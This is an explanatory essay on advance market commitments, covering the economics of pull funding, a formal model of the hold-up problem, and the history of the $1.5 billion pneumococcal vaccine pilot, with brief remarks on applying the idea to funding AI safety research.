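# Advance market commitments for AI safety and other public goods

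## What is an advance market commitment, and what problem does it solve?

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, or to top up its price. Any supplier who meets published conditions qualifies. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the idea in 2004 to get companies to develop vaccines against diseases such as malaria that mostly strike poor countries. Donors have since tried it for a pneumococcal vaccine and for carbon removal, and several people now propose it for AI safety.

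Suppose village water boards want a cheap sensor that detects lead in drinking water, and nobody makes one. The boards could pay about $3 per sensor. Each sensor would cost $2.50 to manufacture, and a company would first have to spend $6 million on research. At a margin of 50 cents, it would need to sell 12 million sensors to recover the research cost, so no company starts.

Now a foundation puts $10 million into a locked account and promises to add $10 to the price of each of the first million qualifying sensors the boards buy. An independent laboratory must first confirm that the type of sensor detects lead at a stated concentration and keeps working for two years. The company must also agree to charge the boards no more than $3. With the boards paying $3 and the foundation adding $10, the company's margin rises to $10.50 per sensor, and it recovers its research costs after about 571,000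 sales.

The foundation pays nothing until the boards buy sensors that have passed the test. If two companies succeed, and the boards buy 700,000 sensors from one and 300,000 from the other, the companies collect $7 million and $3 million. If nobody succeeds before the promise expires, the foundation takes its $10 million back and the companies that tried bear their own losses. Funders like this arrangement, but it can deter companies from trying. A company with only an even chance of earning a possible $10.5 million can expect $5.25 million on average, which is less than the $6 million its research would cost, so it will stay out. The promise therefore has to be large enough to make up for the risk of failure.

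### Why markets supply too little innovation

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less of it for others, and that its maker cannot easily stop people from using. Street lighting is the usual example. Knowledge comes close, since patents and secrecy stop only some of the people who would use it. The argument that private firms therefore invest too little in research goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1962, according to *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026).

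An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who take no part in a sale. A dose of vaccine is a private good because two children can't share it and a clinic can refuse to give it. But the drop in infections that follows mass vaccination is a public good, and it benefits unvaccinated neighbours who paid nothing towards it.

The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, listed four market failures in August 2026 that keep innovation below the level society would want:

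- Benefits spill over to people who never buy the product, so no firm can charge for them.
- Imitators copy an invention that is easy to copy, and compete away the inventor's return.
- A few large buyers, usually governments, bargain the price down until it no longer repays the cost of inventing.
- Political and social pressure limits what the inventor can charge, particularly in a crisis.

Most inventions worth funding face more than one of these problems. Patents are the standard protection against copying, but they let the inventor charge a high price, which shuts out buyers who could have paid what the product costs to make. Where most customers are poor, even a monopoly price brings in little revenue. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) add in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that a poor country, or an aid agency buying on its behalf, may ignore the patent or push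 the price down. Suppliers are reluctant to invest when buyers can force down the price after the money is spent, which economists call the hold-up problem.

*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the capacity to produce 3 billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year (a course is the full set of doses for one person) was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or $5,800 per course of annual capacity. Buyers were paying $6 to $40 per course. The estimate assumes that the pandemic was doing $1 trillion of harm a month, twice the International Monetary Fund's figure for lost output, to allow for damage to health and education. Counting lost output alone halves the total to $8.7 trillion, or $2,900 per course of annual capacity, which is still far more than buyers were paying.

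The comparison is inexact. The $5,800 is an average, and the first billion courses of capacity account for $10.5 trillion of the $17.4 trillion. It also measures the value, over two years, of being able to make one course a year, whereas the price buys a single course. Someone deciding whether to build another factory needs the value of the *next* billion courses, which Castillo and colleagues put at $576 to $989 each, depending on whether the new capacity opened in July or in April 2021. They compare that range with the prices, and even its low end is about 14 times the highest price, so the argument still holds, though the gap is much smaller than the average suggests.

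The price can also overstate a firm's incentive to deliver quickly. *Expanding Capacity for Vaccines Against Covid-19 and Future Pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) describes a firm with a contract to supply a billion vaccine courses at $40 each. The firm earns $40 billion whether it delivers in a month or a year, but delivering in a month takes twelve times the capacity. Everyone else benefits enormously if the firm finishes eleven months sooner.

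AI safety has the same kind of externality. ZEW's *Safe AI Made in the EU* (2024), a policy brief from a German economic research institute, argues that developers capture much of the value of more capable systems but bear only a fraction of the cost of safety failures, and so invest too little in preventing them. New funding may also be available, as the Center for Global Development expects the AI boom to bring between $37 billion and $100 billion a year in philanthropic spending over the next few years. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* suggests that donors whose investments are growing fast may do better to pay for results later than to make grants now.

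### Push funding, pull funding and the relatives of the AMC

Push funding, usually a grant, pays for inputs such as research effort, whether or not the work succeeds. Pull funding pays only for verified results. *Market Shaping*, Renaissance Philanthropy's guide for donors, illustrates the difference with a comparison that Edgar Zapata, formerly of NASA, made between two kinds of government contract. One pays a person to mow the yard, and the other pays a person to try to mow it.

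Paying a team to try is often worthwhile, but a grantmaker has to guess in advance who will succeed, while the applicants know more about their own chances and have a strong incentive to sound hopeful. With pull funding, they risk their own money, so teams that privately doubt their projects tend to stay away. Unfortunately, so do good teams that can't finance several years of work before the first payment. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) therefore describes pull funding as a supplement to direct support for research. The foundation in the example might well give a university a grant for the underlying chemistry while its promise stands.

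An AMC is one form of pull funding among several, and the same $10 million could have gone into any of them.

An inducement prize is a sum announced in advance for meeting a target or beating rival entries. If the $10 million were offered as a prize, the first company whose sensor passed the laboratory's test would receive all of it, even if the company never sold a sensor to a village.

With milestone payments, the foundation would pay out the money in fixed sums for agreed intermediate results, for example $2 million for a working prototype, then $3 million for a successful field trial, and the rest for a production line. Companies get money sooner, which helps the small ones. But the foundation may pay for a prototype and a field trial of something that never reaches production.

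Under an ordinary purchase contract, the foundation would choose one company and order a set quantity at a set price. Any other company that made a better sensor would earn nothing from the contract. Such a contract can still be a form of pull funding if payment depends on success. In 2020, for example, the US government promised Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, payable only if regulators licensed the vaccine or authorised its emergency use. Only Pfizer could receive that money, even if another company developed a vaccine.

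Writers use the term AMC inconsistently. Renaissance Philanthropy reserves "advance purchase commitment" for a deal with a single supplier, yet gives Operation Warp Speed, the American programme behind the Pfizer contract, as an example of an AMC. Clancy and colleagues define an AMC more narrowly, as a fund for top-up payments on a product not yet invented, and acknowledge that the boundaries between mechanisms are blurred in practice. It is more useful to ask whether a newcomer could collect a scheme's money, and whether payment depends on a customer wanting the product, than to ask which label fits.

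The second condition is the market test, which a prize lacks. Kremer and colleagues warn that a prize can produce something that meets the technical requirements but fails its intended users. For example, a vaccine might have side effects that are medically harmless but unacceptable to parents in some country. No one drafting a contract ten years earlier would anticipate every such case. If the country has to pay a little toward each dose, the contract doesn't need to cover them all, because the country can decline to buy the vaccine and the donor then spends nothing.

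### The parts of the commitment

The Center for Global Development's *Design choices* sets out a detailed blueprint for vaccine commitments, which a working group of economists, lawyers and health specialists drew up in 2005. Its parts are a fund, a specification, a judge, a top-up payment, a copayment, a price cap and an end date, and they also apply to other products.

The fund is a capped sum that the sponsor cannot freely take back. The working group relied on contract law to bind the sponsor. Any interested company could sign an open agreement with few obligations, and a company that then delivered a qualifying product was entitled to a second contract guaranteeing the price. In the formal model that Kremer and colleagues later built, the money sits in escrow, meaning a third party holds it for this one purpose. They note that if the donor can still spend it on something else, the basic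 form of the commitment gives a company no reason to invest.

The specification is a written list of testable conditions that a product must meet before payment is due. The working group wanted it to describe results and leave the method open. For example, a specification for a malaria vaccine should set a minimum period of protection against severe malaria without requiring the vaccine to attack a particular stage of the parasite's life.

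The party that will owe money if a product meets the specification should not be the one to decide whether it does, so the blueprint gives that decision to an independent committee. The sponsors fund the committee but cannot use its budget as leverage. The committee may relax a requirement for a useful product that narrowly misses it, but may not make the requirements stricter except in extraordinary circumstances, since companies will have spent years working toward the original ones.

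Three of the parts concern the price of each unit. The top-up payment is the amount the funder adds ($10 in the sensor example). The copayment is what the user pays (the water board's $3), and it provides the market test. The working group wanted it low, because a large copayment would keep poor countries from buying and make companies less sure of their sales. The price cap limits what the supplier may charge, even after the fund is empty. A vaccine maker that had collected the higher price on its early doses would have to keep supplying eligible countries at close to production cost. If it didn't, it would face financial penalties or have to let other manufacturers use the technology. The group set the copayment at roughly this long-term price, so that countries would not face a sudden jump in price when the donors' money ran out.

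Some schemes called AMCs have no copayment. Frontier, a group of buyers led by the payments company Stripe, has committed money to buy carbon removal outright, so the funder is also the customer. No separate user can expose a bad product by refusing to buy it, so the funder has to rely on the specification and the judge to rule out every bad product.

A per-unit payment open to all suppliers will also attract copycats. Under the blueprint, products that qualify within perhaps a year of one another can share the market. The supplier of a later product has to show that it is better than the existing one in some relevant respect. The total number of units that earn the top-up stays the same however many suppliers there are.

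Finally, the promise needs an end date, or at least a way out. The working group, with early-stage vaccines in mind, suggested that after 20 years without a vaccine, sponsors could give notice that the offer would lapse in another 10. It also considered letting the obligation end early if the disease burden fell by more than half, or by more than three quarters, for example because of better insecticides. The committee would make that decision, perhaps by a three-quarters vote, and it could be challenged in court, because a sponsor facing a bill for billions of dollars would benefit from a finding that the vaccine was no longer needed.

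## Why does a promise made in advance change what suppliers do?

A promise made in advance is meant to solve the hold-up problem, in which buyers push down the price once a supplier has already paid to develop a product. The problem is severe for vaccines. Public health authorities, or agencies such as UNICEF, buy most of the vaccines that poor countries use, and a lower price lets them reach more children with a small health budget (Center for Global Development, 2005). One senior industry executive called the discovery of an AIDS vaccine "our worst nightmare", since "we would be forced to give it away".

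Kremer and colleagues built a formal model of the problem and used it to compare different kinds of commitment. All three authors had served on the expert group that advised the donors behind the pneumococcal pilot, and the model supports a change that the group had recommended.

### The hold-up problem, step by step

The model has a firm that can make a vaccine, a poor country that needs it, and a donor that buys it on the country's behalf. In the basic version of the model, the country pays nothing. The donor first announces the terms of any commitment. The firm then pays for research and builds a factory. Finally, the firm and the donor bargain over the number of doses and the price.

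The figures in the last column are invented, and describe a small market.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R | One-off cost of research | Zero for now |
| K | Cost of building enough factory to make one dose a year | $20 |
| r | Yearly interest rate | 10% |
| κ = rK | The same building cost, as a yearly charge | $2 |
| c | Cost of producing one dose | $1 |
| Q | Capacity: the doses the factory can make in a year | The firm chooses |
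| B(q) | Yearly health benefit to the country from q doses | Rises with q, but ever more slowly |
| α | Donor altruism: the fraction of that benefit the donor counts as its own gain | Between 0 and 1 |
| P(q) | The most the donor would pay for one more dose; α times the extra benefit from that dose | $15, less 60 cents for each million doses already supplied |
| β | Bargaining weight: the firm's share of the gain from trade | One quarter |

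Suppose the vaccine already exists, so the firm only has to decide how large a factory to build. If its later talks with the donor fail, neither side gets anything. If they succeed, the firm receives a share β of the gain from trade and the donor gets the rest. The gain is the value of the doses to the donor minus the cost of producing them. The cost of the factory doesn't affect the bargain, because the firm has already paid it and can't get it back.

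If the donor owned the firm, it would enlarge the factory until the last dose was worth exactly what it cost, including its share of the building:

P(Q) = c + κ

In the example, the efficient capacity is 20 million doses a year, because at that level the donor's value for one more dose falls to its full cost of $3.

An independent firm pays the whole $2 a year for each extra dose of capacity but receives only a quarter of what the dose adds to the bargain. It stops building when β(P(Q) − c) = κ, which rearranges to

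P(Q) = c + κ/β

With β at one quarter, the right-hand side is $1 + $8 = $9. The donor's value falls to $9 at 10 million doses, so the factory is half the efficient size. One more dose would be worth $9 to the donor and cost $3 in total, but the firm won't build the capacity to make it.

A full-sized factory would raise the combined gain of firm and donor from $90 million to $120 million a year, but the firm would earn nothing from it, compared with $7.5 million a year from the small one. Even if the donor sincerely promised to share the extra gain, it would have no reason to keep its word once the factory was built. A firm with all the bargaining power would still build the full-sized factory, but the problem gets worse as β falls, and a firm with no bargaining power would build nothing.

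"Efficient" here means best for the firm and the donor together. The donor counts only the fraction α of the country's health benefit, so even 20 million doses is fewer than the full benefit would justify.

### Why a plain top-up leaves the factory the same size

The obvious remedy is to top up the price. In the basic design, the donor locks a fund F in escrow, where it earns interest, and the firm receives a top-up s for each dose sold until the fund is empty at time T. The payments, discounted to the present, have to add up to the fund:

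F = (sQ/r)(1 − e^(−rT))

A larger Q means more top-ups each year and a smaller T, so the total stays at F. Suppose the fund holds $200 million and the top-up is $10 a dose. A factory making 20 million doses a year collects all of it in the first year. A factory half that size collects $100 million at once, and the other $100 million stays in the fund and earns 10% interest. The smaller factory collects another $100 million a year later and the last $11 million the year after that. At 10% interest, those three payments are worth exactly $200 million today, the same amount the larger factory collects.

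The firm keeps only the share β of the fund, or $50 million, because the bargain over price also covers the top-ups. If the firm will receive $10 from the escrow on every dose, the donor can insist on paying less itself. The firm's total profit is what it would have earned without a commitment, plus βF. Since βF is the same at every capacity, the firm builds the same factory as before, and the donor gains nothing from the fund.

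The firm's incentive to build more capacity is exactly zero only if the fund earns the same rate the firm uses to discount future money. If the firm's investors expect 15% a year and the fund earns 5%, delay makes the payments worth less to the firm, so it has some reason to build more. Kremer and colleagues confirm this for a fund whose interest goes to an outside party. A top-up that never runs out also gives the firm a reason to build more, because an extra dose then earns extra money every year, but few donors can commit to paying forever.

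Before the model was published, the Economic Expert Group's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2008) had already warned the pilot's donors that a plain top-up might leave up to two-thirds of poor countries' demand unmet. Its reasons concerned risk more than interest. Companies feared that the demand would never appear, and they could sell the same vaccine for more in rich countries. With few competitors, a company could also supply part of the market from spare capacity and collect the fund slowly. The group judged that $1.5 billion was enough money and that the design was at fault.

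### Tying the fund to committed supply

The remedy is to make the amount a firm can collect depend on how much it undertakes to supply. The pilot adopted a simple rule, which Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works* sets out. (Gavi is the alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries.) Donors divided $1.5 billion over a target of 200 million doses a year, so each dose of committed yearly supply earned a claim on $7.50. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in March 2010. According to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, that entitled each of them to 15% of the fund:

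30 million ÷ 200 million × $1.5 billion = $225 million

The money came as a top-up of $3.50 on each early dose, so $225 million covered about 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply. Under a plain top-up of the same size, a lone supplier making 30 million doses a year could have kept collecting for about 14 years, even without interest, until it had the entire $1.5 billion. Under the pilot's rule, it could get more than $225 million only by promising more doses. A promise of 60 million doses a year would have earned it $450 million.

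The size of the top-up therefore matters much less than it seems. A top-up of $7 would have paid out the same $225 million in half the time. The Economic Expert Group saw an advantage in paying early, because a company then recovers more of its costs before it finds out whether demand will last.

In the model, a fund tied to supply always gives the firm a stronger reason to build capacity than the same fund paid out as a plain top-up. Capacity still falls short of the efficient level because the donor pays one rate for every unit of committed supply. To attract the last few million doses, it would have to pay more for all the others as well, so it settles for fewer, as any large buyer does when its own purchases drive up the price.

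A forcing contract avoids this. The firm gets the money only if it supplies the efficient quantity, and gets none of it for supplying less. The donor then needs to offer just enough to make the large factory as profitable as the small one. Applying the formulas to the invented market gives these results:

| Arrangement | Fund, $ million | Capacity, million doses a year | Firm's yearly gain, $ million | Donor's yearly gain, $ million |
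|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 82.5 |
| Plain top-up | 576 | 10 | 21.9 | 68.1 |
| Best fund tied to supply | 576 | 16 | 19.2 | 96.0 |
| Forcing contract | 300 | 20 | 7.5 | 112.5 |

The donor's gain is net of the cost of the fund. The plain top-up simply transfers $576 million from the donor to the firm. The forcing contract doubles capacity with about half as much money.

A donor could also pay a firm to build the factory itself, under a capacity-forcing contract. Kremer and colleagues doubt that this is safe, since the firm might build a shabby plant and abandon it, or take the payment and sell the factory for another use. It is harder for a firm to cheat when the donor pays for delivered doses. They regard the American government's 2020 contract with Pfizer, which set a fixed payment for a fixed number of doses, as close to a forcing contract.

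All-or-nothing terms require the donor to know the efficient quantity, and therefore the firm's costs. They also put the firm at risk if countries order less than it has built capacity to supply. This risk doesn't arise in the model because everyone in it knows future demand. The Economic Expert Group thought companies might refuse supply commitments unless donors took on some of the risk. In the pilot, Gavi guaranteed to buy 20%, 15% and 10% of the committed doses in the first, second and third years of each agreement.

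In the model, a right to sell can reduce capacity. If the firm can sell at set terms without the donor's consent, the donor knows it will get vaccines even when talks break down, so it bargains harder. When the firm has a weak bargaining position and the top-up is temporary, capacity can fall below what it would have been with no commitment. This is a reason to be careful about the terms of a guarantee, but not much of a reason to refuse one, because a guarantee mainly protects the firm against weak demand, and the model doesn't include that risk.

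### Why the money sits in escrow

If the donor keeps the fund in its own account, then once bargaining starts, each dollar it pays as a top-up is a dollar it can't spend on something else, such as mosquito nets. The top-up gives the firm a dollar and takes one from the donor, so the total gain they have to divide is no larger than it was without the promise. The firm can foresee this when it decides whether to invest. If the fund is in escrow, neither side can get the money except by trading vaccine. The fund then adds to the gain from trade, and the firm gets a share of it.

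The donor must also be unable to collect the interest. If the interest goes back to the donor, the donor earns money for every month that passes without a sale, and the plain top-up again adds nothing to the firm's incentive.

A donor can make its promise credible without putting the money in a separate bank account. In *Creating Markets for New Vaccines Part II* (2000), Kremer argued that, given suitable legal language, credibility depends more on the rules for eligibility and pricing than on where the money is held. The later model is consistent with this, because in it a firm that can sue to stop the donor from diverting the fund is as well protected as one with an escrow account. And an account offers little protection if the donor can decide that no vaccine qualifies. In the pilot, the World Bank held the donors' payments on its own balance sheet, earmarked for the purpose, but donors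 paid in on a schedule or as the money was needed, so the arrangement relied on binding pledges as well as cash.

The pilot's donors also left the bargaining to Gavi, which helps in the model. The firm keeps its factory small partly to make each dose more valuable to the buyer, and so raise the price. The less the buyer values the vaccine, the less the firm gains from doing this. Kremer and colleagues conclude that if two charitable bodies could do the bargaining, the *less* altruistic one should. That advice is sound on price, but such a negotiator may care less about which vaccine it buys.

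### What changes when the product is still distant

The pneumococcal vaccines in the pilot were already in late-stage trials, which made them a technologically close target. A malaria vaccine was a distant one when Kremer and Glennerster made their proposal in 2004. For a distant target the fund has to pay for research as well as factories, so R is no longer zero. The firm goes ahead only if its ordinary profit π plus its share of the fund covers the research:

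π + βF ≥ R, or F ≥ (R − π)/β

In the example, a profit of $7.5 million a year is worth $75 million today. If research costs $175 million, the firm is $100 million short. It keeps only a quarter of the fund after bargaining, so the fund must hold $400 million.

A plain top-up works when a firm is deciding whether to start developing a vaccine, because only the total it will receive matters for that decision. The top-up does not encourage the firm to build a larger factory, so once it has the vaccine it will still build the small one unless the contract also ties the money to supply.

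Kremer and colleagues assume that spending R always produces a vaccine. If the firm had a 50% chance of success, the fund in this example would need to be $1.1 billion.

For a close target, the firm also has a good idea of its production costs, while the donor doesn't. The pilot's expert group interviewed manufacturers and consultants at considerable expense and still couldn't narrow the plausible range of costs by much. The donor therefore has to offer terms that a high-cost firm would accept, even though those terms would overpay a low-cost firm. The donor can reduce the overpayment by asking for fewer doses from any firm that reports high costs, but then fewer children get the vaccine if the costs really are high.

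For a distant target, the firm doesn't yet know its costs either. It will sign if it expects to cover them on average, and the donor doesn't have to pay extra because of private information about costs, since the firm has none. Kremer and colleagues show that this saving can exceed the extra cost of paying for research, making the distant target cheaper for the donor. The result depends on the assumption that research always succeeds. In their less technical paper, Kremer and colleagues point out that researchers working on a distant target usually know more than the funder about their chances of success, so the firm may have important private information after all.

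### The copayment as a kill switch

A specification is also harder to write for a product that nobody has seen. Suppose the firm can skip the research and make, at no cost, a worthless vaccine that meets every written condition. Escrow gives even a well-meaning donor a reason to accept it.

Locking the $400 million in escrow makes the donor's promise credible, but it also gives the donor a reason to accept the worthless vaccine. If the donor refuses it, the money stays locked up. If the donor agrees to buy some doses, the escrow releases the money to the firm, and the two can divide it in the bargain, with $100 million for the firm and $300 million for the donor. A firm that did the research honestly would earn its ordinary $75 million plus the same $100 million, but it would spend $175 million on the research and make no profit. It would therefore rather make the worthless vaccine.

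A copayment lets the recipient country stop the fund from paying for a useless vaccine. If the country must contribute even a few cents per dose before the escrow pays, it will decline a vaccine that does it no good. Kremer and colleagues call this a "kill switch". It gives the firm a reason to do the research, because the firm earns nothing otherwise. The switch matters less for a close target, because the donor can examine existing products before writing the specification.

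The copayment works only if the country really pays it. When manufacturers asked about giving countries cash discounts, the Economic Expert Group advised against it. A supplier receiving $6 a dose could cancel a country's 30-cent copayment by dropping its price to $5.70. The supplier would lose 5% of its revenue, and the country would no longer have a reason to turn down a bad product.

A very poor country may also refuse a good vaccine because it can't afford the copayment. Jorn Sonderholm objected in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that respecting a country's choice may mean paying for a less effective vaccine that its people find culturally acceptable. A donor can learn from the copayment what a government is willing to buy, but that may not be the vaccine that would save the most lives.

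### Rival suppliers and the price after the fund is empty

Competition among suppliers does not always remove the need for supply commitments. When several firms draw on the same fund, a firm with a large factory can collect top-ups before the others do. Kremer and colleagues suggest in their introduction that such rivalry could be enough, writing that a plain top-up does little for capacity "without intense supplier competition". Yet they prove that, with any number of firms, a temporary top-up from an interest-bearing fund adds nothing to capacity, provided the firms would have used all their capacity anyway.

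The discrepancy comes from how the model treats bargaining among many parties. Each firm is paid according to what it adds to the deals the donor could strike without it. A rival already in a deal could empty the fund by itself, so a second firm adds nothing to the payout, however large its factory. If each firm instead kept the top-ups on its own sales, firms would again race for the money. The Economic Expert Group also thought that vigorous competition could make supply commitments unnecessary. The formal result is therefore weak evidence against competition, but it does show that a donor with two or three potential suppliers shouldn't count on rivalry alone. In the model, a fund tied to supply raises capacity however many firms there are.

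When the target is distant, paying several suppliers may require a much larger total fund, because the first inventor can't win the money reserved for later entrants. Kremer and Glennerster's original proposal concentrated the reward on the first vaccine and relied on a price cap to protect buyers afterwards. The pilot's sponsors held money back for newcomers because they expected competition to keep prices down and prevent interruptions in supply.

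The price cap matters most after the top-ups stop, because it keeps the vaccine affordable for poor countries. In the model, the cap also gives a firm less reason to keep its factory small, since the firm can't charge more when doses are scarce. In the invented market, a $3 cap combined with a one-off payment would bring capacity up to the full 20 million doses.

But the firm could threaten to stop supplying at the capped price, and the donor might then give in. So the contract also has to oblige the firm to supply a stated amount. In the pilot, each company had to offer its committed doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each.

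The amount a company must supply later must not depend on how much it chose to sell earlier. An early version of the pilot's rules based each company's later obligation on its highest yearly sales while the top-ups lasted. The Economic Expert Group noticed that a company could reduce that obligation by selling less vaccine during this period. Companies can accept a lower later price if the top-up is larger, but they need a higher one if the obligation lasts longer, because they bear the risk that their costs will rise.

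### When anyone can copy the product

A published method for testing whether an AI model is hiding what it can do may cost as much to research as a vaccine, but an extra copy costs almost nothing, so c and κ are both close to zero. Kremer and colleagues show that when capacity is cheap enough, no top-up to expand it is worth the donor's money. There is no factory to enlarge and no equivalent of 30 million doses to promise. A funder could count downloads, but a supplier could generate them for free.

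The model also requires the supplier's consent to every trade. A vaccine maker can refuse to sell, which gives it at least some bargaining power. An author who has published a method can't stop anyone from using it and earns nothing from users, so π is zero and the fund has to cover the entire cost of the research. The author also can't rely on bargaining for a share of the fund. As β approaches zero, the required fund, (R − π)/β, grows without limit. The author therefore needs a direct legal right to a stated sum, as a prize winner has.

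A published method can be copied for free, so it needs no price cap. But copying also makes it harder to tell who should be paid. Vaccine suppliers can be paid according to their sales, but a rival could rework another supplier's published method and submit it as its own.

The most serious loss is the kill switch, which lets buyers reject a product by refusing to pay for it. A country that won't pay 30 cents for a vaccine goes without it, so its refusal is evidence of how little it values the vaccine. But a laboratory has no reason to pay for a published method it can use for free, however good the method is. The funder would have to rely on the specification and the judge alone, as Frontier does with carbon removal, and a specification is hardest to write for research that nobody has done yet.

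## What happened when donors tried it for pneumococcal vaccines?

The first AMC was a $1.5 billion pilot that ran from 2009 to 2020. It subsidised vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The vaccines have saved a great many children's lives. It is far less clear how many of them the AMC saved, because two companies had nearly finished their vaccines before donors promised anything, and Gavi spent a lot of its own money on the same doses.

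### From a proposal to a pilot

The idea was circulating among development economists in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Statecraft's interview *How to Shape a Market*, but Kremer gave it a definite form. In 2000 he wrote two companion papers, *Creating Markets for New Vaccines*, one on the rationale and one on the design. In 2004 he and Glennerster published a book-length version, *Strong Medicine*. Kremer later explained in Chicago Policy Review's *A Better Way to Vaccinate the World* (2021) that he wanted both invention and access, rather than trading one for the other by strengthening or weakening patents.

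The Center for Global Development's working group began meeting in February 2003 and published its blueprint, *Making Markets for Vaccines*, in April 2005. The blueprint proposed a market worth about $3 billion, according to the Knowledge Portal on Innovation and Access to Medicines. Two of the group's 24 members refused to sign it. Ruth Levine, who co-chaired the group with Kremer and Alice Albright, gives their reasons in the Center for Global Development's *Dispute over Pneumococcal Vaccine Initiative* (2009). Donald Light objected to the concept and the analysis. Jon Andrus of the Pan American Health Organization worried that the scheme would leave out middle-income countries, such as those in Latin America.

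Finance ministers of the G8, a group of large economies, took up part of the proposal and asked the World Bank and Gavi to develop it. According to a press article reposted by the Center for Global Development, six diseases were in contention. AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis were the harder targets. The easier ones were rotavirus, which causes diarrhoea in children; human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer; and pneumococcus. A committee of health experts picked pneumococcus. In February 2007, Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway and Russia together pledged $1.45 billion, and the Gates Foundation added $50 million. The parties signed the legal agreements in June 2009.

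Kremer and Glennerster had wanted to pay for vaccines that needed years of research, but the pneumococcal vaccine needed hardly any. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) gives two reasons why donors chose it. First, pneumococcus was killing more than 800,000 children under five a year, over 80% of them in countries that Gavi supported. Second, donors could find out quickly whether an AMC was workable if they used a nearly finished vaccine. The drug company Wyeth already sold a vaccine against seven strains in rich countries. Wyeth and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) were each testing a successor that added strains responsible for 12–25% of serious infections in poor countries.

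There was probably a political reason too. Kremer and colleagues point out that a company with a product close to market has more to gain from lobbying than one with an early idea, and that politicians get little credit for a vaccine that arrives after they leave office. They suggest launching several AMCs together, so that those with quick results can help build support for the slower ones.

Because the pilot targeted a nearly finished vaccine, it could test whether an AMC gets factories built and doses delivered, but it could provide little evidence about whether an AMC gets a vaccine invented. According to Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an evaluation that Gavi commissioned, it was well understood in 2006 that the AMC would not speed up the two late-stage vaccines. Some of those involved did hope that it would bring in a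 third manufacturer.

### The terms and the first contracts

Each company had to supply its promised doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. The top-up raised the price to $7 for only about the first fifth of those doses.

The buyers were 73 countries that had been poor enough to qualify for Gavi's support in 2003. To take part, a country had to be vaccinating at least 70% of its infants against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The poorest countries paid 20 cents of the long-term price of $3.50 a dose, and Gavi paid the rest.

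Gavi paid that $3.30 from its general budget, and over time these payments add up to far more than the AMC fund. Snyder and colleagues calculated that if companies supplied the full target of 200 million doses a year for ten years, Gavi would spend $6.3 billion on top of the donors' $1.5 billion. They thought the greatest doubt about demand was whether Gavi could find this money. Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* shows that Gavi sent UNICEF $448 million for the vaccine in 2019, of which only $74 million came from the AMC fund.

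Four companies expressed interest in October 2009: GSK, Pfizer (which had bought Wyeth), and the Indian firms Serum Institute and Panacea Biotec. Only GSK and Pfizer had a vaccine to sell, and for ten years they were the only suppliers.

| Agreement signed | Company | Doses promised a year | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK | 30 million | $225 million |
| March 2010 | Pfizer | 30 million | $225 million |
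| December 2011 | GSK | 18 million | $135 million |
| December 2011 | Pfizer | 18 million | $135 million |
| July 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $180 million |
| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $195 million |
| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $142.5 million |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute | 10 million | $75 million |

The first agreements covered only 60 million of the 200 million doses targeted. Snyder and colleagues had simulated the scheme and found that even a single supplier should have been willing to provide the whole amount. They couldn't establish whether the companies or Gavi had held back. Boston Consulting Group later attributed much of the shortfall to the buyers. In the first three rounds, UNICEF deliberately ordered less than the demand it forecast to keep money for a third manufacturer, and GSK and Pfizer expanded less than they otherwise might have.

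Countries then asked for more vaccine than was available. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) reports in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that the shortfall reached up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, caused delays in 23 countries, and meant that an estimated 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine. Supply later caught up, and UNICEF's purchases rose from 58 million doses in 2013 to 164 million in 2016.

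### Lower prices, a third supplier and the end of the fund

Prices fell slowly. GSK cut its price from $3.50 to $3.05 a dose in 2017. Pfizer made several small cuts and by 2019 charged $2.90 a dose for vaccine in four-dose vials, though its single-dose vials still cost $3.30. Gavi expected these reductions to save $546 million over the life of the contracts.

The World Health Organization approved the Serum Institute's vaccine in December 2019. That month MSF called on Gavi to stop paying GSK and Pfizer and give the money to another manufacturer with a cheaper vaccine, as Healio's *MSF* (2019) reported. About $262 million of the fund was left. In June 2020 the Serum Institute agreed to supply its vaccine at $2 a dose, 43% below the AMC's starting price, and received $75 million from the fund. Two days after it signed, the donors moved all the remaining money to a new fund for COVID-19 vaccines,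 according to *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020). By subtraction, that was about $187 million.

The pilot closed that year, but the supply contracts run until 2029. Secure PCV's *What's new in pneumococcal disease control?* (2026), from a network of vaccine scientists, reports that in 2024, 67% of the world's one-year-olds had received three doses. Coverage was 65% in the World Health Organization's Africa region, 88% in South-East Asia and only 23% in the Western Pacific.

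The $2 vaccine has spread less than one would expect from its price. Nine low- and middle-income countries use it, including India and Kenya. Secure PCV lists 25 Gavi countries with coverage high enough to consider dropping from three doses per child to two, and 21 of them use Pfizer's vaccine. Gavi anticipated this problem in 2019. A new manufacturer can offer its lowest price only at high volume, and it can't reach high volume until countries switch. Pneumococcal vaccine took $1.47 billion of Gavi's $5 billion vaccine budget for 2021–2025, more than any other vaccine.

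Andrus's worry about middle-income countries was also justified. Those outside Gavi often pay $12 to $15 a dose. They could buy the $2 vaccine through UNICEF or the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), but most don't. Cuba is the only country that buys it through PAHO.

### What the vaccine achieved

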